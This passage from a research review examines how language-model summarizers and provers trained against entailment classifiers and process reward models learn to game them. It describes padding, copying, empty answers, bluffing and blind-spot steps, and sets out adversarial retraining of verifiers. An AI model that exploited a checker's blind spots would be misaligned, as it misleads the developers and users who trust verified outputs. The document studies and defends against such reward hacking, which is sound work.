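| People: article supports everything | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People: captures the main idea | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People: no unnecessary details | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Summary words that occur in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The share of human judgements that found a summary supported rose from 27.3 to 56.6 percent, and this gain is real. Three people judged each of the summaries of 100 articles and had to answer "no" if anything deviated even slightly. The published margins of about 5 points treat all 300 answers as independent, although the three judgements of one summary are related. Counting only 100 independent cases would widen the margins to 9 or 10 points, and the rise would still be far outside them. Q², which was not used in the training,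 rose as well. Filtering the training data with the same classifier achieved much less.

### The gap between the classifier and the raters

The gap between the classifier's approval rate and the human raters' was 36.6 points after ordinary training, 38.1 after reinforcement learning with the weaker penalty, and 43 or 44 for the other two models. These gaps are approximate because the classifier scored the whole test set, while the raters scored only 100 summaries.

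The classifier can become less reliable even when the gap stays steady. If the shares hold for both samples, the raters rejected 72.7 percent of the summaries after ordinary training, and the classifier must have approved at least half of those (at least 36.6 percent of all summaries). After reinforcement learning, the raters rejected only 43.4 percent, but the classifier's false acceptance rate rose to at least 88 percent (at least 38.1 percent of all summaries). The summarizer had stopped making most of the errors that the classifier could detect, and the classifier missed nearly all of the errors that remained.

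Summaries the classifier approved were still more likely to be supported after reinforcement learning than after ordinary training. At most 60 percent of them could have satisfied the raters after reinforcement learning, compared with at most 43 percent after ordinary training. Part of the gap between the classifier's approvals and the raters' judgments also comes from the raters' strictness, since their instructions ruled out probable inferences that entailment datasets allow.

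Roit and colleagues had raters check 100 summaries from their best model, and a majority judged 39 of them unsupported. In 28 of the 39, the error was a small added detail, usually a name, number, place or job title, and the classifier had approved most of these summaries. One summary called a man the Irish ambassador although the article never mentioned his job. He was in fact an ambassador, so the classifier may have relied on facts learned in training, as the models tested by McKenna and colleagues did. Roit and colleagues acknowledge that training can't remove errors that the reward fails to detect.

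### What the summarizer changed

To see how summaries gained approval, the researchers followed 60 cases from the model with the stronger penalty in which the verdict changed during training, mostly from rejection to approval. In 27 cases, the summarizer dropped a detail, such as the suspected crime behind an arrest. In 13, it replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. In 16, it changed the main claim.

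Dropping or broadening a detail is a legitimate way to make a summary true. It probably helped here, since raters also found the shorter summaries more concise and more focused on the main idea. In a proof, the same change gives a valid intermediate conclusion that may be too weak for the next step.

The summaries also became slightly more extractive, taking more of their wording from the article. The share of their words that appear in it rose by 6 percentage points, and the average copied stretch grew from roughly 0.79 to 0.98 words, far short of whole sentences. Roit and colleagues interpret the higher share of shared words as a sign of fewer invented details. It could also be a sign of more copying, and these figures can't distinguish the two.

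The room for improvement depended on the data. On a collection of Reddit posts, 94.1 percent of the summaries already passed the classifier after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 99.4 percent and shortened the summaries only slightly, from 27.7 to 26.6 words.

### Weaker penalties and smaller models

Lowering α raised classifier approval, shortened the summaries and made them less similar to the BBC's own opening sentences. It also improved human ratings, so the stronger penalty held back real improvement along with any cheating. The two models in the table also differ in sampling temperature, which controls how varied the generated text is. The model with the weaker penalty used the higher temperature, so α alone may not explain the result. Roit and colleagues didn't test any α below 0.1, so the experiment doesn't show how weak the penalty can get before it does harm.

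Model size made a bigger difference. With the same settings, summarizers with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at roughly the original length, but one with 220 million cut its summaries to half their original length while its approval rate climbed. The researchers call this hacking the reward. They suggest that larger models can satisfy several demands at once, and that a larger starting model gives a better penalty because it assigns low probabilities to uninformative summaries. A lower sampling temperature, which they chose for stability, limited the shortening. The small model's approval rate then rose from 52.4 to 79.9 percent while its summaries shrank only from 20.5 to 17.7 words.

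In this experiment, the weakest summarization model exploited the reward most crudely. Stronger models might still exploit it, since all the models trained for a limited time against the same large classifier, and the classifier missed most of the large model's remaining errors.

### The same reward with a newer checker

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that the problem persisted with a better checker and a larger writing model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write answers of several sentences based on retrieved passages. The reward was the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B classified as supported. The table shows the results on one set of questions, with and without two remedies, a KL penalty like Roit's and a penalty for copying. A sentence counts as empty if the checker accepts it when given only the question.

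| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Contains the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 words | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

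The reward rose in every case, but the answers got worse. Copying raises the reward because copied sentences are rarely unsupported. On one collection, human annotators judged 12.2 percent of the models' own sentences unsupported, but only 1.9 percent of the copied ones. The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the answers became shorter and less informative. XSum summaries are a single sentence, so Roit's summarizer couldn't improve its score by leaving out doubtful sentences, which may be why it did better.

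Pham and colleagues propose giving a sentence credit only if the passages support it and it is neither copied nor empty. They test for empty sentences with a form of premise ablation. They also compare each sentence with the other sentences generated for the same question, instead of rewarding whole answers, so an empty sentence gains no credit from good sentences in the same answer.

The tests covered four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the share of unsupported sentences among those the models wrote themselves fell by 38 percent, as measured by Gemma-4-31B, a language model not used in the training. The number of supported sentences per answer rose by 46 percent according to another checker, though it belongs to the same MiniCheck family as the reward. Two language models that compared whole answers rated the results about equal to the untrained model's, and rated every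 other training method lower.

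## What a prover learns when it is trained against the checker

The summarizer that Roit and colleagues trained against an entailment classifier became more accurate, although by the end the classifier missed nearly all the errors that remained. A prover trained on step scores could do worse and end up writing more invalid steps than before. The argument that this will happen has four premises:

- The checker accepts some invalid steps.
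- The prover can write those steps.
- They earn more reward than the valid steps the prover can write.
- Nothing else in the training penalises them.

If all four premises are true, training makes the invalid steps more frequent. There is little doubt that checkers accept invalid steps, since those that Sadeddine and Suchanek tested on EntailmentBank and FOLIO accepted between 23 and 71 percent of them. But these are averages, and for training it matters more whether one kind of invalid step passes nearly every time. BERT, for example, always took the "then" part of an "if" sentence as established. Whether the other premises hold depends on the prover and the design of the reward.

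### A case in which invalid steps pay better

Suppose a prover earns 1 for each accepted step and 0 for each rejected one. The checker accepts 87 percent of valid steps. When the prover makes a genuine attempt, it finds a valid step 60 percent of the time. Otherwise it writes an ordinary invalid step, and the checker accepts a quarter of those. The average reward for a genuine attempt is therefore

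0.60 × 0.87 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.62.

The checker also accepts 95 percent of steps that state a rule's result without showing that the rule's condition holds. The prover can write such a step whenever the text contains a rule, and its average reward for doing so is 0.95.

The blind-spot step still scores higher than the genuine attempt when rejected steps lose points. With a 1-point deduction for each rejection, the blind-spot step averages 0.90 and the genuine attempt 0.24. Even a prover that found a valid step every time would score lower than the blind-spot step, because the checker rejects 13 percent of valid steps but only 5 percent of blind-spot ones. Without the deduction, that prover would average 0.87 and the blind-spot step 0.95.

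If blind-spot steps passed only 70 percent of the time, the outcome would depend on how fast the prover improved. Genuine attempts would pass 62 percent of the time at first, and would pass more often than blind-spot steps once the prover found a valid step on 73 percent of its attempts.

A simple training method shows the course this can take. In each round, the prover writes many steps, the checker discards those it rejects, and the prover learns to write the remaining kinds of step in the proportions that are left. Each round thus multiplies the share of each kind by its pass rate, and the shares are then rescaled to 100 percent. Suppose 2 percent of the steps are blind-spot steps at the start, and the rest are genuine attempts with the success rate above:

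| Round | Valid steps | Ordinary invalid steps | Blind-spot steps | Steps accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 39% | 2% | 63% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 0% | 5% | 87% | 83% |
| 20 | 84% | 0% | 16% | 88% | 73% |
| 40 | 47% | 0% | 53% | 91% | 43% |
| 80 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 95% | 7% |

For the first few rounds, training works as intended, because it removes the ordinary invalid steps. After that, blind-spot steps gradually displace valid ones, while the acceptance rate keeps rising. This calculation rests on the optimistic assumption that the prover can learn to find a valid step every time it tries. If it kept succeeding on only 60 percent of those attempts, blind-spot steps would make up more than half of the total after ten rounds, instead of about 40 percent.

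Learned reward models in general show a similar decline. As summarised in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) found that a model optimising a learned substitute for the real objective eventually gets worse at the real objective. Larger reward models delayed this but did not prevent it.

### Why average accuracy says little

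The checker in the table never changes, so it judges each kind of step as well in round 80 as it did at the start. The share of its verdicts that are correct still falls from 81 to 7 percent, because the prover now writes the kind of step the checker judges badly. A developer who had tested the checker on the untrained prover's steps would have measured 81 percent. Errors on that kind of step accounted for only 2 points of the missing accuracy then, so fixing them would have seemed hardly worth the effort.

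Selection has the same effect without any training. Suppose an untrained prover writes 50 candidates for each step, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If blind-spot steps always score highest, one of them wins whenever at least one is among the candidates. The chance of that is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64.

A kind of step that makes up 2 percent of the prover's output would thus make up 64 percent of what the system keeps.

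A checker that will face an adapting prover therefore needs a different test, one that measures how often it is wrong when the prover is trying to be accepted. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) designed such a test in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. Their prover tries to persuade a verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is right. After training both models on two algorithmic tasks, they froze the verifier and optimised the prover's messages directly to convince it, and the verifier still worked. But their verifier had trained against the prover, whereas entailment classifiers normally learn from a fixed set of sentence pairs.

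### Mathematical reward models as training signals

Tiwari and colleagues used this kind of test to compare two families of process reward models for mathematics. Skywork's models estimate, at each step, the probability that the solution will succeed, so the last step's score serves as the score for the whole solution. Qwen's model looks for the first error, so the lowest step score is used instead.

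The researchers first tested fixed solutions. GPT-4o edited them in eight ways, four that kept the meaning and four that should have lowered the score. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two models with seven billion parameters:

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
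| Made shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced by another | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models mostly ignore changes of wording, as they should, but they also miss some corrupted reasoning. Skywork's model barely reacts to an unfounded assumption, and Qwen's barely reacts to a missing question, which fits what Xu and colleagues found when they removed questions. When the question is replaced, Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's model reliably penalises the mismatch while Qwen's largely misses it, but their averages show a larger drop for Qwen's, so the result is hard to interpret. Some of the inserted assumptions may also be harmless. In one example, the solution to a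 remainder problem assumes without reason that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not affect the rest of the calculation.

They also searched for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The smallest Skywork model was highly vulnerable to these strings, while the larger Skywork and Qwen models were mostly robust.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained a prover, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. Its only reward was the score that a process reward model gave its solutions. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

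With the smallest Skywork model as the judge, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4 percent. To test how much of the gain came from wording, Tiwari and colleagues had the prover's solutions to the following year's problems rephrased. Training had raised the average score on those problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing cut it to 0.472. So wording alone accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 percent.

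The remaining 57 percent of the gain persisted after rephrasing, so it depended on content. It is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained prover's solutions as elaborate but flawed. Scoring a paraphrase of each step instead of the original might remove the gain from wording, but not the gain from content.

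The result also shows that a test on fixed text can greatly underestimate how much style affects a checker's scores on text that a prover learns to write. In the earlier test, rephrasing changed Skywork's scores by 0.02 on average. After training, it changed them by 0.17. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed solutions went to the larger Skywork model and the prover trained against the smaller one.

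With Qwen's model as the judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The prover had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, and Qwen's model scores a solution by its worst step, so adding more steps could only lower the score. This is the same exploit as the empty replies that Cheng and colleagues saw, and it would also work against an entailment classifier that accepted steps that contain no claim.

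These experiments support the first three premises, but in conditions that strongly favoured exploitation. The prover was so small that it could hardly solve the problems at all, so genuine attempts received almost no reward and nearly any other strategy scored higher. The reward also included no check of the final answer. Process reward models differ from entailment classifiers too, because they learn to predict whether a mathematical solution is correct rather than whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, so the two may miss different errors.

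### Whether genuine attempts can catch up

A more capable prover might improve quickly enough for genuine attempts to win. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this competition in tasks where one answer can be checked and the other cannot. Their main task used puzzles in Datalog, a simple logic language. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a goal, and the model must answer whether the goal can be derived. To answer that it can't, the model has to list everything that can be derived, and a program checks the list. A correct list earns a reward of r. The model can also answer "derivable" without a proof and earn b whether or not that is true, so it can bluff when the goal cannot be derived.

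If the model's lists are correct with probability p, a genuine attempt earns p × r on average. The simplest prediction is that honest answers survive training when

p × r / b > 1.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on Datalog, on finding bugs in Python functions, and on school mathematics problems where the model could say "I don't know". They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honest answers at 20 percent or less. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that began with a ratio above 1 collapsed, while runs that began well below 1 usually did.

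When the ratio started just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved during training. In one set of four runs that started at 0.95, the share of honest answers fell as low as 6 percent in one run, but all four recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. The model's lists had become correct 86 or 87 percent of the time, up from 77, which pushed the ratio above 1. In four comparison runs, genuine attempts were rewarded at random at the initial success rate, so improvement did not increase the reward. All four collapsed.

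In the worked case, the ratio of the reward for a genuine attempt to the reward for a blind-spot step starts at 0.62 / 0.95, or 0.65. Even if the prover found a valid step every time, the ratio would reach only 0.87 / 0.95, or 0.92, because the checker rewards a valid step less than a blind-spot one. The prover therefore cannot recover. In the Datalog runs, a correct list received a higher reward than a bluff, so skill could eventually decide the outcome. With the milder blind spot, which passes 70 percent of the time, the ratio starts at 0.89 and can reach 1.24, so the prover may recover if it improves before it stops making genuine attempts.

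Training also favored the bluff because "derivable" is the right answer on puzzles whose goal can be derived, and being rewarded for it there made the model more inclined to give it everywhere. In the experiments, this effect made honest answers drop at first even in runs just above the threshold, almost to zero on the Python task, before they recovered. A prover could develop a similar habit with reasoning steps. Stating a rule's result is valid and earns a reward when the premises establish the rule's condition, and the prover could carry this over to cases where nothing establishes it.

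Raising the reward for the honest answer helps only up to a point. On the Python task, when the initial ratio was 3, the two models tested became too inclined to report a bug. After training, they labeled only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before.

A better remedy was to train the model first with a reward ratio that strongly favoured genuine attempts, then lower the ratio. On a harder version of the puzzles, models trained this way ended at 78 to 82 percent honest, while those trained at the lower ratio from the start ended at 20 to 47 percent. This suggests using reliable feedback to improve a prover's ability to find valid steps before relying on a weak checker.

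The models that collapsed had learned to give different answers, but they still held the information needed to tell the two kinds of puzzle apart. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish derivable from underivable goals. After the collapse, the same probe still scored a random derivable puzzle above a random underivable one in 92 to 99 percent of comparisons. If provers behave the same way, a prover that writes invalid steps may still hold information about which steps are valid. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from one type of puzzle and a model with three billion parameters.

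### What the training record cannot show

Developers would want to notice the decline and stop it, but the data that training produces do not reveal it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse training with a fixed, imperfect verifier. They write p for the share of all answers that the verifier accepts and q for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With a dot for the rate of change, the share of correct answers falls while the reward rises whenever

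p × q̇ > (1 − q) × ṗ.

The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming worse, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. Between rounds 5 and 20 of the worked case, acceptance rises by one point, while the share of accepted steps that are invalid grows from 5 to 18 percent. Over these rounds, the loss is about ten times the gain.

A developer who sees only which steps the checker accepted sees a small improvement. Moya and colleagues prove that better monitoring of the same data can't fix this. The record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct, so no method that uses only this record can detect the accepted errors, or guarantee to reduce them without also reducing correct answers. The theorem doesn't cover someone who reads the steps and knows enough to judge them, because their judgment adds information that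 isn't in the record.

The theorem also applies to a KL penalty like the one Roit and colleagues used, because the penalty depends only on the model, not on which answers are correct. In the worked case, the penalty would slow both the spread of blind-spot steps and the earlier gains in valid ones. Stopping around round 5 would be ideal, but the acceptance rate doesn't show when that point has come. Such penalties may still help in practice, but a developer needs separate evidence to know whether they have.

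Moya and colleagues also show that wrong answers the checker accepts can spread even when they receive no more reward than correct ones. The same parameters produce all answers, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can raise the probability of accepted errors even more. In a small simulation, the result depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. With half wrong, correctness fell throughout. With 30 percent wrong, it rose and then fell, and with 10 percent wrong, it rose for as long as the simulation ran.

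They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the earlier ones were wrong, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30 percent correct answers, 30 percent wrong answers the verifier would accept and 40 percent answers it would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

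Their remedy is to audit some or all of the accepted answers with a reliable check, then adjust the training to make the errors found less likely. The share of correct answers was 97.2 percent when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2 percent when a quarter were. The task was built to be exploitable and the audits were always right, whereas people who check reasoning steps disagree, sometimes often.

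The worked case gives an idea of how much auditing a prover might need. Suppose an auditor checks a share a of the accepted steps, and any invalid step the auditor finds earns −1 instead of 1. A blind-spot step then earns 0.95 × (1 − 2a) on average, and a genuine attempt earns 0.52 + 0.10 × (1 − 2a). Genuine attempts earn more once a exceeds about 19 percent. A more skilled prover needs less auditing, and a little over 4 percent is enough for one that finds a valid step every time.

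### The closest studies of provers

The direct test would be to train a prover on an entailment classifier's step scores, then have people who haven't seen the scores judge whether its steps are valid. No such study seems to have been published, although one could easily exist among the many recent papers on step-level rewards.

Two studies trained provers on EntailmentBank with rewards other than an entailment classifier. In *From Sentences to Proof Trees*, Gupta (2026) first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the human-written trees, then continued with GRPO. The reward compares each generated tree with the human one, including the wording of intermediate conclusions, the order of the steps and the length of the proof. It therefore penalises a valid step that differs from the human version, and could reward an invalid step that closely resembles it. Because no classifier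 judges whether a conclusion follows, the study doesn't test whether a prover learns to exploit one. The earlier system *RLET* (2022) also used step rewards designed to match the final evaluation metric.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) is closer in method but concerns mathematics. It trains a proof generator with rewards from a separate trained verifier. When the developers asked the generator to assess its own proofs, it tended to call them correct and was less rigorous than the verifier, so they also rewarded it for accurate self-assessment. A prover's judgement of its own steps may therefore not be a reliable safeguard unless it is also trained to judge them accurately.

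The closest studies reward individual sentences of reasoning for being supported by a given text. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether the evidence entails each sentence, and combines this reward with one for a correct final answer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses HHEM-2.1, a classifier that judges whether a sentence is faithful to a text. When the final answer is correct, each sentence earns 1 if the classifier judges it faithful and −1 if not. When the answer is wrong, all of the reasoning earns −1.

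Making the reward depend on a correct answer addresses the fourth premise. In the worked case, a blind-spot step scores 0.95 and a genuine attempt 0.62. If reasoning with blind-spot steps reached the right answer less than 65 percent as often as genuine reasoning, the prover would no longer gain by using the blind spot. The answer check doesn't penalize an invalid step that still leads to the right answer. It also doesn't help when the prover must prove a given statement, as in EntailmentBank, because the conclusion is fixed in advance.

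Rewarding only the answer can even make the reasoning worse. When Nie and colleagues trained a small model this way, its final answers became more faithful to the text, but more of its chains of reasoning contained unsupported sentences. Before training, the text supported 67 percent of the model's answers to questions about news articles, but 94 percent of its chains already contained at least one unsupported sentence.

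The model also exploited their step rewards by padding its reasoning. Asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier, it kept restating who had directed which film. It gave both birth dates but never compared them. The classifier approved the repeated sentences because the text supported them. Nie and colleagues added a penalty for sentences that closely resemble an earlier one and another for repeated word sequences. They also had the model restart its reasoning from just before the first unsupported sentence, to give it a better continuation to learn from.

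With all these measures, the share of the weakest model's answers that the text supported rose from 66 to 80 percent on average over five sets of questions, and its score for correct answers rose from 45 to 62. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21 to 8 percent in chains with correct answers and from 41 to 14 percent in the other chains. When the researchers left out the restarts, the share of supported answers was only 67 percent, so the classifier's reward did little for faithfulness without them.

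These figures are evidence against the idea that any prover trained on step scores will collapse, but they don't show whether its steps become more valid. Qwen3-32B, a language model, judged the trained models by comparing each sentence with the source text. This tests whether the text supports a sentence, not whether a conclusion follows from the premises the prover cites for it. Nie and colleagues had students label 200 responses sentence by sentence, but only to measure the classifier, which had 86 percent precision and 83 percent recall. They report no human judgements of the reasoning the models wrote after training against it.

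## Retraining the checker on the prover's invalid steps

The checker in the worked case failed because it stayed the same while the prover changed. A developer can let the checker change too, by training it on the invalid steps it has accepted. One round of this loop has five stages:

1. Train the prover against the current verifier.
2. Collect steps that the verifier accepted.
3. Have a more reliable judge label them valid or invalid.
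4. Add the labelled steps to the training data and retrain the verifier.
5. Train a prover against the new verifier and see what passes.

Other ways of improving a verifier rely on fixed material. NLProofS damages valid steps in ways chosen in advance, Weir and colleagues had GPT-4 label one large batch of generated arguments, and debiasing methods discount a shortcut that somebody has already described. In the loop, the examples are invalid steps the prover has found that pass the verifier, so nobody has to guess the weakness beforehand.

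### What each stage needs

The judge is the hardest part to supply. Moya and colleagues' theorem means that the labels have to come from a source outside the training record, which could be people, known answers, a logic solver or a stronger model. If the judge accepts the same invalid steps as the verifier, retraining on its labels will make the verifier more confident that those steps are valid.

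The developer also has to decide how long to train the prover before collecting steps. In the worked case, finding 100 invalid steps takes about 1,800 labels after 5 rounds of training, 560 after 20 and 180 after 40, because blind-spot steps make up a growing share of what the verifier accepts. But a prover trained that long writes little except one kind of invalid step, so each pass through the loop would repair only one weakness. Collecting steps at several points in training gives a more varied sample.

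The retraining data needs valid steps that resemble the invalid ones. If every new example with an "if" in its premises is invalid, the checker can learn to reject all steps that use rules, much as BERT learned to reject passives after training on HANS-style pairs.

The final test needs a fresh prover, because the steps collected earlier can show only whether the verifier now rejects those same steps. Tiwari and colleagues, whose prover exploited two fixed reward models, recommend a trial run of reinforcement learning before deploying a process reward model.

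### People as the opponent

Entailment researchers have run this loop with people as the prover. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave crowd workers a passage and a label and asked them to write a conclusion that fitted the label but the current classifier would get wrong. The workers saw the classifier's probabilities and could try 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. Two other people checked each conclusion the classifier got wrong, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a stronger classifier on all the data so far and started again with new passages.

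Three rounds produced about 163,000 training pairs. In the first, workers tried to fool BERT. In the later rounds, a program picked one of several RoBERTa classifiers at random for each attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single one.

The classifier became harder to fool. In round 1, 18.3 percent of workers' attempts fooled it and had their label confirmed, compared with 8.1 percent in round 2. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, while round 3 added news, fiction and other sources. The rate in round 3 was 8.6 percent overall and 6.9 percent on Wikipedia passages.

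The next table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in percent. Each round's test set contains only pairs that the classifier from that round misclassified, and random guessing would score 33%.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| With round 1 added | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
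| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 92.9 | 91.0 |
| With all three added | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Each round's data greatly improved scores on that round's test but barely improved them on the next round's. This is partly because the round 3 workers kept searching until they fooled a model trained on rounds 1 and 2, so that model was bound to do badly. BERT gives a fairer comparison because the round 3 workers were not trying to fool it. Training BERT on the first two rounds raised its score on the round 3 test only from 28.8 to 33.4 percent, which is chance level, and adding the round 3 data raised it to 46.1 percent.

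On separate tests, adding the data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent but barely changed its scores for negation (61.9 to 62.2) and misleading word overlap (67.9 to 67.4). The workers often used numbers to fool the model, and numbers appeared in 38 percent of a sample of round 1 pairs. A loop like this removes the weaknesses that its opponent exploits, and a prover trained by reward may find different ones than the workers did.

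Three rounds may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on a small scale, with ten passages and 550 new conclusions per round. Some workers tried to fool a RoBERTa classifier that the researchers updated after each round, some tried to fool a classifier that never changed, and some wrote without any classifier. The test set was nearly 1,000 pairs that specialists wrote without trying to fool a model.

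For the first four rounds, the classifier trained on ordinary data was the best. By round 20, the classifier trained on data from the updated opponent made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, and it beat the one trained on data from the unchanging opponent. Workers fooled the updated opponent less and less often, while their success against the unchanging one stayed about the same. The lower error rate is good evidence that the loop can improve judgement on material that nobody designed as an attack. However, the test used the same ten passages as the training data, so it measured generalisation to new conclusions but not to new premises.

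### A trained opponent

A model can produce far more attacks than crowd workers can. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the workers with a prover from the GPT-4 family and trained it in alternation with a smaller verifier on school mathematics problems with known answers. In each round, they first trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning, telling it each time to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded a helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that did.

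The reward is based on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above the batch average. If a wrong solution scores 0.8 above the average, the sneaky prover gets a reward of 0.8 and the helpful prover gets −0.8. Any solution below the average gets −1 in either role, so correctness affects the reward only when a solution convinces the verifier more than average.

After each round, Kirchner and colleagues attacked the verifier with new provers trained only to be sneaky. The attacks took longer to succeed in later rounds. When the verifier was about a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by the computing power used in pretraining, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. Training was unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size,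 and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to it, though they did not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

They also ran the loop without roles, rewarding the prover only for its verifier score, as in the worked case. Each round ended when the prover's accuracy fell below 20 percent. This collapse generally took longer to occur in later rounds, but verifiers of one size lost some of their gains along the way. Resistance to the other two attacks increased only sometimes.

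Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, moved adversarial training to single steps. Their generator alters a correct step from a human-written solution. It gets a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model gets 1 for a correct judgment and −1 for an incorrect one. Both are Llama models with eight billion parameters, trained alternately with five updates each.

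The errors in the altered steps became subtler during training. One problem involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, and the task is to find the probability that the second roll shows a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly gave the probability as 2/6 if the first roll is odd and 1/6 if it is even, but then averaged the two to get 1/4. The first roll is odd with probability 1/3, so the correct result is 1/3 × 2/6 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 2/9.

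The reward model then checked the steps of four language models as they solved problems. Juneja and colleagues report that this made accuracy 3.4 points higher than with the best reward model trained without an adapting opponent, though a plain average of the results they list gives about 2.3. Used as a training reward, it raised the accuracy of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on a set of mathematics problems from 76.8 to 86.8 percent. Training with the rival reward model reached 83.0 percent, and rewarding only correct answers reached 80.0 percent.

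A prover trained on these step scores did not collapse, unlike the one that Tiwari and colleagues trained. But it was also much more capable, and its genuine attempts would have earned reward from the start, so the retrained reward model may not fully explain the difference. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether the steps behind the answers were valid.

### Forgetting and cycling

A verifier retrained only on the newest failures may forget the older ones. Three studies avoid this by keeping old data. Nie, Williams and colleagues added each round's data to the earlier data, and RoBERTa's score on the round 1 test rose from 68.7 to 73.8 percent as they added later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues restarted the verifier from the same initial state each time and trained it on solutions from all the earlier provers. Juneja's reward model is trained half on correct human-written steps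 and half on steps from current and past versions of the generator. None of the three reports results without the old data, so they show that forgetting can be avoided but not how severe it would be.

Kirchner and colleagues used the same number of solutions per problem in every round, so each earlier prover's share of the data shrank as the rounds added up. They tuned the data mixture for one verifier size and reused it for the others.

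Cycling is a related danger. Suppose the verifier learns to reject unsupported conditions, the prover switches to reversed rules, and the verifier then relaxes about conditions while it learns about rules. The two could chase each other indefinitely without the verifier getting better overall. Juneja and colleagues expected this and used an update that damps such swings:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η × (2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)).

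Here z is the parameters of both models, F is the current gradients, which determine the direction of each model's next update, and η is the size of that update. Subtracting the previous gradient corrects for the direction the opponent was already moving in. They also penalised both models for drifting from their starting points and rewarded them for varied output. In one test, using an ordinary update lowered average accuracy from 85.2 to 79.2 percent, and removing the reward for variety lowered it to 80.9 percent.

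These results suggest that stability matters, but accuracy is only an indirect sign of cycling. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game converges under assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy. They say they don't claim to find the equilibrium in practice.

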